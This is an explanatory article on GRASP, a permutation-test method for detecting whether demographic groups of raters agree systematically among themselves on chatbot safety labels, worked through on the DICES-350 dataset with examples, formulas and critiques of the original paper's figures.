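# GRASP: measuring whether groups of raters disagree about AI safety labels

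## What GRASP is for and what data it needs

GRASP (Group Associations in Perspectives) is a statistical method for finding out whether people who share a demographic trait, such as age, gender or race, agree with one another more than with everyone else when they label content as safe or unsafe. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues posted a first version of *GRASP* in November 2023 and published it in June 2024 in the proceedings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google Research and the ninth at the University of Cambridge.

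### Safety labels and the majority vote

Companies that build AI systems need examples of harmful and harmless output, and they get many of them by paying people to judge. These people are called raters, or annotators in much of the literature. A rater reads an item, here mostly a conversation between a person and a chatbot, and labels it safe, unsafe or unsure. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers use these labels as training data, to supply the reward signal that steers a model during training, and to evaluate the finished model. Language models now do some of this labelling, but evaluators still check them against human labels. They collect several human ratings for each item, merge them into one, and measure how often the AI judge agrees with the result, as *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under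 Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) explains.

That merging step is called aggregation. It turns several raters' labels for one item into a single label, most often by majority vote. The reasons for it are mostly practical, since a standard classifier learns from items that each have one right answer, and scores such as accuracy compare predictions with that answer. Another reason is an old assumption that raters disagree because some of them made mistakes, which a vote cancels out. This assumption is reasonable when the question is whether a photograph contains a cat, but much less obviously so when the question is whether a chatbot's reply is harmful.

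A majority vote hides how many raters disagreed and which groups they belonged to. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user proposes to look for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot answers cheerfully that it will be there when the user returns. Of 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe, and the rest were unsure. A majority vote gives "unsafe", the same label the conversation would have received if all 104 had agreed. But 70% of the 23 Black raters chose "unsafe", compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. In a pool of only those White raters, "unsafe" would have fallen well short of a majority.

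A single striking conversation proves little, because a search through hundreds of conversations and a dozen groups will turn up some large gaps by chance. Oesterling and colleagues studied the whole dataset that this conversation comes from. They fitted short, readable rules to the majority label within each demographic group and compared them with rules fitted to the overall majority. For most groups, they found rules that picked out conversations the group called unsafe and the majority called safe. Training a model only on the majority labels would leave out those objections. Their rules can only add reasons for calling something unsafe, so they cannot pick out conversations that a group finds harmless but the majority calls unsafe.

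Aggregation also lumps together disagreements with different causes. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish raters who misunderstood the task, raters who read a vague policy differently, and raters who hold different values. A developer should retrain the raters in the first case and rewrite the policy in the second. In the third, the developer has to decide whose view should count, and using a vote means making that decision without anyone noticing.

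### The question GRASP answers

Suppose six women and four men label a batch of conversations, and every conversation splits six to four. The women might always vote one way and the men the other, or the four dissenters might change from one conversation to the next in no particular pattern. Both cases have the same amount of disagreement and could produce the same majority labels. But if the split follows gender, the majority label is the women's label, and a developer who had hired six men and four women would have got the opposite labels. Changing the mix of men and women would make no systematic difference if the dissent had no pattern.

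GRASP is a way to tell these situations apart. The analyst compares agreement within a group to agreement between that group and all other raters, then checks how often a gap of that size occurs among randomly drawn groups. The method does not show why a group differs. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that further work is needed to separate disagreement worth keeping from disagreement caused by, say, poor training.

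The practical motive for GRASP is deciding which raters to recruit. Raters can vary by age, gender, race, region, education and many other traits, and no budget is large enough to cover every combination. The traits that matter also differ by task. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite earlier work on sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative) in which raters of different races disagreed systematically, while men and women did not differ significantly. For chatbot safety, they cite Homan and colleagues as finding little difference by race or gender alone, but differences between intersectional groups (raters who share two or more traits, such as Latine women). A developer who checked only one trait at a time could miss these differences.

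### What the data must contain

The analysis needs two tables, which Prabhakaran and colleagues call **Y** and **Z**. **Y** has a row for each item and a column for each rater, so Y<sub>ij</sub> is the label that rater *j* gave item *i*. **Z** has a row for each rater and lists that rater's traits. A group is the set of raters **Z**[Π] who have the traits in a list Π, such as {gender = man, age = Gen Z}, and the analyst works with those raters' columns of **Y**.

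Few datasets come in this form. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* that dataset builders commonly collect three to five labels per item and merge them before release, and that public datasets often omit the identifiers that would link one rater's labels across items. Nobody can recover the individual labels from the merged ones. The identifiers matter because a strict rater tends to be strict across items, so fifty "unsafe" labels from one strict woman are not fifty independent pieces of evidence about women. Raters should report their own traits. In both datasets that Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed, raters gave consent, described themselves, and could decline any demographic question.

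GRASP also needs enough raters per item. Measuring agreement within a group requires at least two of its members to label the same item, which rarely happens for a small group when each item has only three to five raters. For example, if five people are drawn at random for each conversation from a pool of 104 that includes nine White men, two or more White men would label only about 6% of conversations. In a set of 350, that leaves about 20 conversations for measuring whether White men agree with each other.

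With a small panel, the majority label also depends more on who happens to be on it. If many panels of five were drawn at random from the people who rated the lynching-tree conversation "safe" or "unsafe", about one in four would have a "safe" majority.

Research on a related problem, how many labels it takes to tell reliably which of two AI models is better, also suggests that many raters per item are often needed. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found that even five to ten responses per item are not enough for many common measures. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) found that the smallest workable total number of labels almost always involved more than ten raters per item. Pandita, Welty and colleagues simulated comparisons from the chatbot dataset that GRASP uses, keeping track of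 each rater across items. The design with the fewest labels that reliably detected a deliberately worsened model used 40 or 100 raters per item, depending on the measure. On a set of social media comments, however, one label per item was enough for some measures. These studies also do not establish how many raters a comparison between demographic groups requires, which Pandita and colleagues leave to future work.

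Panels stay small because every extra rater adds to the cost of every item. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* gives this cost as one reason why so few studies have examined the effect of ignoring disagreement.

The cleanest design has every rater label every item, but GRASP doesn't require this. It also runs on D3, the paper's second dataset, in which 4,309 raters from 21 countries labeled 4,554 social media comments, with about 24 raters per comment.

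### DICES-350

The main dataset is DICES-350 (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety). Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues built it to study how demographic groups within one country differ (*DICES Dataset*, 2023), and several of them later wrote the GRASP paper.

They started from about 8,000 conversations in which people had been instructed to provoke a chatbot into saying something undesirable or unsafe. They selected 350 of at most five turns each, with equal numbers already labeled "safe" and "unsafe". Nearly 22% of the 350 concern race and 14% concern politics, though experts judged more than 40% of the 350 benign. Because the sample is adversarial, its share of unsafe labels doesn't show how often a chatbot responds unsafely in ordinary use.

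The researchers aimed to recruit 120 raters in the United States, with equal numbers in each of the twelve combinations of three age groups (Gen Z, Millennial, and Gen X or older) and four racial or ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latine and White). They recruited 123, some of whom described themselves as multiracial. Each rater labelled all 350 conversations and then answered the demographic questions.

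The team then removed 19 raters for low-quality work, which left 104. Some had finished suspiciously fast compared with the median of 120 seconds per conversation, and some had given every conversation the same label. Homan and colleagues, who worked with the same 104 people, list an unusually high rate of disagreement with other raters as another warning sign. They add that someone inspected each suspect's answers by hand before removing anyone. Using disagreement as a warning sign is slightly awkward in a dataset meant for studying it, because it can flag a sincere rater with unusual views. The removals were also uneven, since comparing the counts before and after shows that 14 of the 19 were men and none was Latine.

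Each rater answered 16 safety questions about each conversation: eight on harmful content, four on unfair bias, one on misinformation, one on political affiliation, and two on company policy about polarising topics and endorsements. The possible answers were "no", "yes" and "unsure". A fixed rule then reduces one rater's 16 answers to one label:

- if any answer is "yes", the label is unsafe;
- if there is no "yes" but at least one "unsure", the label is unsure;
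- if every answer is "no", the label is safe.

So a conversation needs only one fault to count as unsafe. This is a sensible way to think about safety, but it affects any measure of agreement. Two raters count as agreeing even when one objects to misinformation and the other to bias. Mistakes also add up over the 16 questions. A rater who wrongly answered "yes" 2% of the time, independently on each question, would mark about 28% of harmless conversations as unsafe.

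Some raters also seem to have misread the task. The interface highlighted the chatbot's last reply as the part to judge, but Oesterling and colleagues found raters who consistently chose "unsafe" when the user was offensive and the chatbot's reply was acceptable. They describe their data as the labels of all 123 raters, so some of the raters who did this may be among the 19 whom the GRASP analysis leaves out.

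With 104 raters and 350 conversations, the grid holds 36,400 overall labels. Just over 60% are safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

The pool is large by the standards of the field, but it thins out quickly once race and gender are crossed, as the counts from Prabhakaran and colleagues show:

| Race or ethnicity | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| Black | 16 | 7 | 23 |
| Latine | 12 | 10 | 22 |
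| Multiracial | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| White | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| All | 57 | 47 | 104 |

Nine White men or nine Asian women represent very large populations, and four multiracial women give only six pairs of people to compare. Replacing one or two members could noticeably change a group's result. Having each person rate 350 conversations doesn't solve this, because it gives more information about these particular raters but none about other people in the same group.

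### A discrepancy in the age groups

The race and gender totals in the GRASP paper match those in the DICES paper. The age totals do not.

| | Gen Z | Millennial | Gen X or older | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited (Aroyo and colleagues) | 56 | 36 | 31 | 123 |
| After removals (Aroyo and colleagues) | 49 | 28 | 27 | 104 |
| Summed from the GRASP table (Prabhakaran and colleagues) | 34 | 28 | 42 | 104 |

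Fifteen people appear as Gen Z in one paper and as Gen X or older in the other. The GRASP figures are inconsistent with the recruitment figures. They include 42 raters of Gen X or older, but Aroyo and colleagues recruited only 31. They also include 34 Gen Z raters out of the 56 recruited, which would mean that 22 were removed, but the team removed only 19 raters in all.

Homan and colleagues report that 55% of Gen Z raters called the lynching-tree conversation unsafe, which also favours the DICES count of 49. Twenty-seven out of 49 raters is 55%, but no whole number out of 34 rounds to 55%, since 18 is 53% and 19 is 56%.

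The error may be only in the printed table, or the GRASP calculations for age may have used the same grouping. The released dataset records an age group for every rater, so a recount could show which totals are right. Rerunning the age analysis on those groups would show whether its results change.

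## How to measure agreement within and between groups

Comparing agreement within a group to the group's agreement with everyone else requires a measure of each. Prabhakaran and colleagues offer three such pairs. Their main results use IRR (inter-rater reliability) and XRR (cross-replication reliability), which compare pairs of raters. Plurality size and voting agreement treat each group as a block of voters. Negentropy and cross-negentropy use the full distribution of labels. For all six measures, higher values mean more agreement.

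A made-up example is small enough to work by hand. Three raters in group A and three in group B label four conversations, with 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe:

| Rater | Conversation 1 | Conversation 2 | Conversation 3 | Conversation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Everyone agrees about conversations 1 and 4. Most of group A objects to conversation 2, and most of group B objects to conversation 3.

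### IRR and XRR

Raters who never read the conversations would still agree quite often. If two people each pick "safe" at random 90% of the time, they will agree on 82% of conversations. IRR corrects for this. GRASP uses a standard version called Krippendorff's alpha:

IRR = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the share of rater pairs who gave a conversation different labels, averaged over conversations. Expected disagreement is the share that would differ if someone shuffled the group's labels among the conversations. An IRR of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

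Group A has three pairs of raters, which makes 12 comparisons over four conversations. Two show disagreement, both on conversation 2, so observed disagreement is 2/12 = 0.167. The group gave five 1s and seven 0s. Those 12 labels form 66 pairs, and 5 × 7 = 35 of them mix a 1 with a 0, so expected disagreement is 35/66 = 0.530. The IRR is 1 − 0.167/0.530 = 0.686. Group B has the same counts and therefore the same IRR.

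XRR applies this idea to pairs with one rater from each group. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, introduced it to compare two rounds of labelling of the same items, such as the same videos labelled in two cities. They built it on Cohen's kappa, an older agreement score that allows the two sides to use each label at different rates:

XRR = 1 − (observed disagreement between groups / expected disagreement between groups)

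Each conversation has 3 × 3 = 9 cross-group pairs, for a total of 36. Six pairs disagree on conversation 2 and six on conversation 3, so the observed disagreement is 12/36 = 0.333. The expected disagreement is calculated by pairing each of A's 12 labels with each of B's 12. Of those 144 pairs, 5 × 7 + 7 × 5 = 70 differ, or 0.486. XRR is 1 − 0.333/0.486 = 0.314, less than half the agreement within either group.

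Anyone reimplementing GRASP should check how their code calculates expected disagreement. Prabhakaran and colleagues describe a calculation that keeps each rater's own mix of labels fixed, whereas standard alpha pools the group's labels. Keeping each rater's mix fixed would make the IRR here 0.667. Alpha also includes a small-sample correction that XRR lacks, and without that correction the IRR would be 0.657. The correction has little effect in DICES-350, where even the smallest group gave 1,400 labels.

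### Plurality size and voting agreement

Plurality size is the share of a group's raters who chose the group's most popular label for each conversation, averaged over conversations. In group A the shares are 1, 2/3, 1 and 1, so its plurality size is 0.917. Group B has the same plurality size.

Plurality size does not correct for chance agreement, so a group that calls nearly everything safe gets a high score. In DICES-350, White men have the highest plurality size of any combination of race and gender, at 0.835. Latine women have a plurality size of 0.745 but a higher IRR, 0.238 compared with 0.218 for White men. Plurality size also does not depend on how the remaining raters split. Six "safe" and four "unsafe" labels give 0.6, and so do six "safe", two "unsafe" and two "unsure".

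Voting agreement is Krippendorff's alpha between two groups' lists of plurality labels, with one label per conversation in each list. Group A's list is 1, 1, 0, 0 and group B's is 1, 0, 1, 0. They differ on two of four conversations, so observed disagreement is 0.5. The eight labels form 28 pairs, of which 4 × 4 = 16 contain a 0 and a 1, so expected disagreement is 16/28 = 0.571. Voting agreement is 1 − 0.5/0.571 = 0.125.

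Like any majority vote, this measure ignores the size of each majority, so one rater changing sides can flip a close result, especially in a small group.

### Negentropy and cross-negentropy

Entropy measures how evenly a group spreads its labels. It is 0 when everyone chooses the same label, and it reaches its maximum, ln *n*, when the group divides equally among *n* labels. Negentropy is that maximum minus the entropy, averaged over conversations:

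negentropy = average of (ln *n* + Σ *p* ln *p*)

Here *p* is the share of the group choosing a label, and the sum runs over the labels. With two labels, a unanimous conversation scores ln 2 = 0.693. Group A's two-to-one split on conversation 2 scores 0.057, so the group's overall negentropy is 0.534. Unlike plurality size, negentropy distinguishes the two ten-rater splits above. With three possible labels, 6–4–0 scores 0.43 and 6–2–2 scores 0.15. But it doesn't correct for chance either, and small groups tend to score high. The seven Black men in DICES-350 have a negentropy of 0.502, which is above the 0.411 for all 23 Black raters but below the score expected for a random group of seven.

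Cross-negentropy replaces the second *p* with *q*, the other group's share. The result depends on which group comes first. It also has no finite value when the second group never uses a label that the first group does, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. This happens on conversation 2, where two members of group A chose "unsafe" and nobody in group B did. An analyst needs a rule for such cases, and Prabhakaran and colleagues do not give one.

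Their DICES-350 results for gender show all six measures side by side:

| Measure | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| IRR | 0.187 | 0.160 |
| XRR | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Plurality size | 0.707 | 0.685 |
| Voting agreement | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Negentropy | 0.419 | 0.362 |
| Cross-negentropy | 0.394 | 0.404 |

At least one of the two cross-negentropy figures is higher than the textbook definition allows. Under that definition, cross-negentropy cannot exceed the negentropy of the group that comes first. Women, whose negentropy is 0.362, come first in one direction, so that figure should be at most 0.362, but both are higher. The calculation must differ from the textbook one, perhaps in how it handles zeros, which is a reason to put little weight on this measure until someone checks the code.

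IRR and XRR are also far lower than the other scores. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that alpha may overcorrect for the surplus of safe labels, and that large groups contain many more pairs who can disagree. The second explanation seems doubtful because alpha uses the average disagreement per pair, which stays about the same when more raters of the same kind are added. A simpler explanation for the gap between an XRR of 0.175 and a voting agreement of 0.800 is that one man's labels poorly predict one woman's, but individual quirks largely cancel out when 47 men and 57 women vote as groups.

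### GAI and DSI

The group association index (GAI) combines the two kinds of agreement into one number:

GAI = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and all other raters = IRR / XRR

In the six-rater example, the ratio is 0.686/0.314 = 2.18 for both groups. The definition allows other pairs of measures, but dividing plurality size by voting agreement would make little sense, because only voting agreement corrects for chance.

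A GAI above 1 means that members agree with one another more than with outsiders. A GAI of 1 means that knowing who belongs to the group doesn't help predict who will agree. This can happen on an easy task, where IRR and XRR are both high, or on a confusing one, where both are low. A GAI below 1 means that members agree with outsiders more than with one another. Prabhakaran and colleagues take this as a hint that some other division matters more, for example that the group contains subgroups that agree more with people outside it.

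The baseline of 1 is approximate because GAI is a ratio of two estimates. In D3, the set of social media comments, raters aged 18 to 30 from Oceania have a GAI of 0.932, which is higher than expected for a random group. GRASP therefore compares a score with those of shuffled groups rather than with 1.

The diversity sensitivity index (DSI) for a demographic axis, such as gender or race, is the highest GAI among the groups on that axis. In DICES-350, men's GAI is 1.071 and women's is 0.916, so the DSI for gender is 1.071. Prabhakaran and colleagues prefer the maximum to the average because someone recruiting raters wants to know whether any group on the axis differs from the others.

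### Two causes of a high GAI

GAI's main weakness is that a group can score high either because its members see things differently from everyone else or because they apply the same views more consistently.

Wong and colleagues supply the means to separate these. They start from a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. Random error in two sets of measurements makes them look less correlated than they really are, and Spearman's formula undoes this. By analogy, Wong and colleagues show that

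XRR ≈ *r* × √(IRR<sub>A</sub> × IRR<sub>B</sub>)

where *r* is the true correlation between the two groups' average labels for each item. Rearranging gives what they call normalized XRR, an estimate of *r*:

normalized XRR = XRR / √(IRR<sub>A</sub> × IRR<sub>B</sub>)

Raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur made four million judgements of facial expressions in videos. In this data, across 31 labels and three pairs of cities, normalized XRR and Spearman's corrected correlation had a correlation of 0.99 with each other.

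The next step is not in either paper, but it follows directly. Putting the approximation for XRR into the definition of GAI gives

GAI<sub>A</sub> ≈ (1/*r*) × √(IRR<sub>A</sub> / IRR<sub>B</sub>)

The first factor reflects differences in view, and the second reflects how consistent the group is compared with the others. Two situations with the same GAI show why this matters:

| | Same views, less noise | Different views |
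|---|---|---|
| Group's IRR | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Others' IRR | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| True correlation | 1 | 2/3 |
| XRR | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Group's GAI | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Others' GAI | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| Normalized XRR | 1 | 0.67 |

In the first situation, recruiting more raters from the group would give a developer cleaner labels but no new perspective. In the second, it would add a perspective the other raters lack.

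Such cases occur in real data. For the label "awe", Budapest's IRR is 0.117 and its XRR with Mexico City is 0.082, so its GAI is about 1.4. Its GAI for "contemplation" is higher, about 1.7. Yet normalized XRR is 0.69 for awe and 0.90 for contemplation, so the two cities' views are closer on contemplation. Budapest's GAI for that label is high mainly because Mexico City's raters were so inconsistent, with an IRR of 0.051.

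Since *r* cannot exceed 1, a difference in views can only raise GAI. By this approximation, a GAI below 1 always means that the group is less consistent than the other raters. The cause could be carelessness or real disagreement within the group, and the formula does not distinguish between them.

A few erratic raters can have a large effect on a group's agreement scores. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya et al., 2024) applied GRASP to 5,000 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, then removed the raters who scored lowest on a quality measure that rewards agreement with others. Twelve of those removed were Republicans. Republicans' IRR rose from 0.185 to 0.307, and their GAI rose from 0.783 to 1.119, crossing 1 even though no remaining rater changed a label. The filter favours agreement by design, so the higher GAI isn't necessarily more accurate.

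### Gender in DICES-350

Normalized XRR needs the IRR of the group and of everyone outside it. Prabhakaran and colleagues publish both for gender, because there the raters outside one group are simply the other group. The calculation is

0.175 / √(0.187 × 0.160) ≈ 1.01

A true correlation can't exceed 1, but an estimate can be slightly higher. So men's GAI of 1.071 and women's of 0.916 don't indicate that the two groups had different views about which conversations are unsafe, only that the men were a little more consistent with one another than the women were.

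The GAIs alone lead to the same conclusion. When two groups make up the whole pool, multiplying their GAIs cancels the consistency factor and leaves 1/*r*². Here the product is 0.98, close to 1. If both GAIs are clearly above 1, the groups' views must differ to some extent. Pandita and colleagues found a similar pattern in offensiveness labels on YouTube comments about US cable news. Men had a GAI of 1.196 and women 1.044, which puts normalized XRR at roughly 0.90.

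Normalized XRR can miss a difference in strictness between groups. Suppose two groups' item averages correlate perfectly, but one group calls 25% of conversations unsafe and the other 35%. Normalized XRR would still be about 0.97, although the stricter group would outvote the lenient one on some conversations.

DIVE, a set of 1,000 AI-generated images that a demographically balanced pool rated for harm, is an example of this. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) reports an IRR of 0.2384 for men and 0.2533 for women, and an XRR of 0.2434. The normalized XRR is therefore 0.99, although women's GAI of 1.04 passes an uncorrected significance test. But Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), who built the dataset, report in *Whose View of Safety?* that women rated the images as more harmful to themselves than men did, with averages of 1.08 and 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 4. Men and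 women largely agreed on which images were worse but differed on how bad they were. An analyst should therefore also compare the groups' average ratings or their shares of unsafe labels.

### What to report beside GAI

GAI also becomes unstable when XRR is close to zero. Raters within each of Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur agreed well about "contentment", with IRRs of 0.449 and 0.636, but Wong and colleagues found an XRR of −0.034 between the two cities. They attribute the negative sign to estimation error. Mexico City's GAI would be about −13, and a slightly different error could have made it +13. GAI is therefore uninterpretable here, even though this is one of the clearest group differences in their data.

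Small changes in XRR can also change GAI substantially in less extreme cases. The highest GAI in D3 is 2.225, for raters over 50 from the Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries), with an IRR of 0.137 and an XRR of 0.061. If XRR were 0.02 higher, GAI would be 1.7, and if it were 0.02 lower, GAI would be 3.3.

The DSI has these problems too, and because it takes the maximum, it also hides every group below it. For race and gender combined in DICES-350, the DSI is 1.262, which is the GAI of White men. Asian women have a GAI of 0.540, which is much further from 1 but has no effect on the DSI. A developer would want to know about that low GAI, whether it comes from a split within the group or from poor instructions. The maximum also tends to rise with the number of groups, so an axis with ten groups is more likely to have a high DSI than an axis with two.

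Reporting IRR, XRR and normalized XRR beside every GAI is safer. For an axis with more than two groups, this also requires calculating the IRR among all raters outside each group. The GRASP paper's tables omit this figure, but anyone with the labels can compute it.

IRR and XRR help show why a group's GAI is above 1, and the reason can differ between groups. Black raters in DIVE have a GAI of 1.12, which Rastogi and colleagues explain by high XRR and low IRR. That would produce a GAI below 1, and their table instead shows an IRR of 0.26, higher than the XRR of 0.23. White raters have a GAI of 1.06, with the highest IRR and XRR of the five ethnic groups. If the overall IRR of 0.24 roughly matches the IRR among raters outside each group, normalized XRR is about 0.93 for Black raters and 0.99 for White raters. By that estimate, Black raters' views differed somewhat from those of the rest of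 the pool, while White raters mostly shared the pool's views and applied them more consistently.

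## How to test a group difference, and what DICES-350 shows

Chance alone will move a group's GAI away from 1, and the effect is largest in small groups. The nine White men in DICES-350 have a GAI of 1.262, which means little unless we compare it with the GAI of randomly picked groups of nine raters.

### Why ordinary tests fail

Most textbook tests assume that observations are independent, but labels that share a rater or a conversation are not. If differences in raters' strictness accounted for 10% of the variation in labels, a standard formula for clustered samples implies that the nine White men's 3,150 labels would carry about as much information on their rate of "unsafe" as 88 independent labels.

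Agreement scores have a similar problem. Nine men form 36 pairs, and each man belongs to eight of them, so one erratic rater affects more than a fifth of the pairs. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore use a permutation test, which doesn't assume that labels are independent.

### The permutation test

The test has five steps:

1. Calculate the measure, such as GAI, for the real group.
2. Shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters. Each rater keeps all their labels and receives another rater's whole profile.
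3. Calculate the measure again for the people who now have the group's traits.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Find the share of shuffled scores that are more extreme than the real one. This share is the p-value.

Shuffling doesn't move the labels, so each rater's leniency and each conversation's difficulty stay the same. Each profile moves as a whole, so every shuffle also produces exactly nine "White men". The shuffled scores therefore show how much GAI varies among groups of nine when the traits are unrelated to the labels. There are about 2.7 trillion ways to choose nine people from 104, so in practice an analyst uses a random sample of shuffles.

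The six-rater example is small enough to list all 20 ways of choosing which three raters form group A. Four of them give a GAI of 2.18, four give 1.48, four give 0.88 and eight give 0.68. The real group A is one of the four with the highest GAI. Choices tie because A3 and B2 gave identical labels, so swapping them changes nothing, and because groups A and B have the same GAI.

The published formula counts only shuffled scores strictly larger than the real one. There are none here, so it gives p = 0, which would mean that chance could never produce this result. The correct p counts ties and is 4/20 = 0.2, because random assignment would produce a score this high one time in five. Six raters are too few for this test because, even without ties, the real split is one of only 20, so p could not fall below 0.05 however sharply the raters divided.

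Exact ties should be rare in DICES-350, so the rule matters there mostly when no shuffled score beats the real one. The usual fix is to count the real grouping as one of the shuffles, which keeps p above zero.

The formula also counts shuffled scores in only one direction: those lower than the real score if the real score is below the shuffled median, and those higher than it otherwise. With a cut-off of 0.05, 5% of chance results therefore count as significant at each end, or about 10% in all. Doubling the p-value would fix this. Both points are based on a reading of the printed formula, and the code may differ.

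### Correcting for many tests

The DICES-350 analysis covers 20 groups: three by age, two by gender, five by race, and ten by race and gender together. If none of these traits were related to the ratings, 20 tests at a true 5% error rate would produce one false positive on average.

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false findings among the results an analyst reports. The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold. With 20 tests and a 5% limit, the threshold is 0.05/20 = 0.0025 for the smallest p-value, 0.005 for the next, and so on up to 0.05. The analyst finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold, then reports that result and every result with a smaller p-value as significant. If the p-values are half the size they should be, as the printed formula implies, the actual limit is 10%.

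Prabhakaran and colleagues report significance both before and after this correction. They regard the work as exploratory and worry that a strict rule would hide real differences. They also limited how many combinations of traits they examined, to reduce the risk of chance findings.

The DICES-350 table in the GRASP paper reports 140 tests, covering seven measures for each of 20 groups. Before correction for multiple testing, 32 results are significant at 0.05. Chance alone would produce about seven, or 14 if the cut-off lets through 10% of tests where there is no real difference. The 32 results are not independent, because the measures are related and the groups overlap. For example, Latine women make up 12 of the 22 Latine raters. Six results remain significant after correction, and four of them are for White men.

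### The results

No age or gender group differs significantly from chance on any measure. The GAIs for age run from 0.966 to 1.052, though someone needs to recheck them because the age groups don't match those in the DICES paper. Six groups have a significant GAI, all of them defined by race or by race and gender. The table adds multiracial women for comparison:

| Group | Raters | IRR | XRR | GAI | Significant? | Normalized XRR (rough estimate) |
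|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.262 | After correction | 0.89 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.196 | Before correction only | 1.00 |
| All Latine raters | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.139 | Before correction only | 1.01 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.130 | Before correction only | 1.00 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.752 | Before correction only | 1.05 |
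| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.540 | Before correction only | 1.17 |
| Multiracial women | 4 | 0.041 | 0.131 | 0.312 | No | 1.54 |

The last column is not in the paper, and it relies on an estimate of the IRR among the raters outside each group. The published gender figures imply an IRR of about 0.173 for the whole pool. Subtracting each group's contribution leaves an IRR between 0.16 and 0.18 for the raters outside it. The calculation becomes unreliable for very small groups, where it gives estimates of 1.17 and 1.54 even though the maximum is 1.

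Multiracial women have the GAI furthest from 1 in the analysis, 0.312, but it isn't significant because GAI varies widely among random groups of four raters.

### Latine women and White men

Latine women and White men both have high GAIs, but probably for different reasons. Latine women have the highest IRR and the highest XRR, and their XRR remains significant after correction. They agree with outsiders more than the outsiders agree with one another. Their estimated normalized XRR is 1, so there is no sign that they hold a separate view. These 12 women seem to apply roughly the same standard as everyone else, but more consistently. Black women seem to do the same.

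This may also explain a result from *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a test of whether an AI judge can stand in for human raters. Four language models passed on DICES-350 when the test drew panels from the whole pool. When they had to pass in each of 13 demographic groups, three failed, all among Latine raters. The paper treats this as misalignment with that group. But raters who agree unusually well with one another may also be harder for a model to match, so the failures don't necessarily mean that Latine raters hold different views.

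The evidence for a distinct view is stronger for white men. They chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly 3 to 1, compared with less than 2 to 1 in the whole pool. Their voting agreement with everyone else is 0.446, compared with 0.543 for the nine Asian women and 0.562 for the nine multiracial men, so group size alone probably doesn't explain white men's lower agreement.

Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute White men's high agreement to this preference for "safe". The preference explains their plurality size of 0.835, but not their IRR, which corrects for chance agreement. It also doesn't explain much of the gap between their normalized XRR of 0.89 and 1, since a difference in strictness of about this size would lower XRR only to about 0.97. White men may therefore also differ in which conversations they consider worse. But the estimate for Asian women is off by at least 0.17, so the 0.89 for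 White men, also a group of nine, could be noise.

A caption in the paper's appendix describes White men as having significantly less agreement than other groups, as measured by negentropy and plurality size. But the table gives them the highest values on both, and both results remain significant after correction. The main text also describes them as highly cohesive, so the error is probably in the caption.

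### White raters as a whole

For all 25 White raters together, the conclusion depends on the measure:

| Measure | White raters | Compared with random groups of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| IRR | 0.145 | Lower, not significant |
| GAI | 0.908 | Lower, not significant |
| Plurality size | 0.744 | Higher, significant before correction |
| Voting agreement | 0.552 | Lower, significant after correction |

White raters look unremarkable on GAI alone, but their plurality size suggests that they are unusually united, and their voting agreement shows that they often vote differently from everyone else.

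These results are compatible because a lean towards "safe" raises plurality size and can also change the result of close votes, which lowers agreement with other groups' plurality labels. The group's overall figure also doesn't show that IRR is 0.218 among its nine men and 0.114 among its 16 women.

Voting agreement matters most to a developer who plans to use majority labels. Suppose the plurality labels from a group, and those from everyone else, are each a quarter "unsafe" and the rest "safe". With a voting agreement of 0.552, White raters and everyone else would then give different labels to about 59 of the 350 conversations. For Black raters, whose voting agreement is 0.796, the number would be about 27.

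### What multilevel models add

Homan and colleagues studied the effect of demographics with Bayesian multilevel models. They combined the DICES-350 labels with two earlier rounds covering 990 other conversations, for a total of 252 raters in the United States and India and about 101,000 ratings. Their main model gives each rating an underlying score:

score = the rater's own strictness + the conversation's own harmfulness + effects of race, gender, age, education and round + effects of combining race with each of the other four

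A higher score makes "unsafe" more likely and "safe" less likely, with "unsure" in between. The separate terms for raters and conversations account for the dependence that GRASP handles by shuffling. Because the model is Bayesian, it also gives the probabilities that an effect exists and that it is large.

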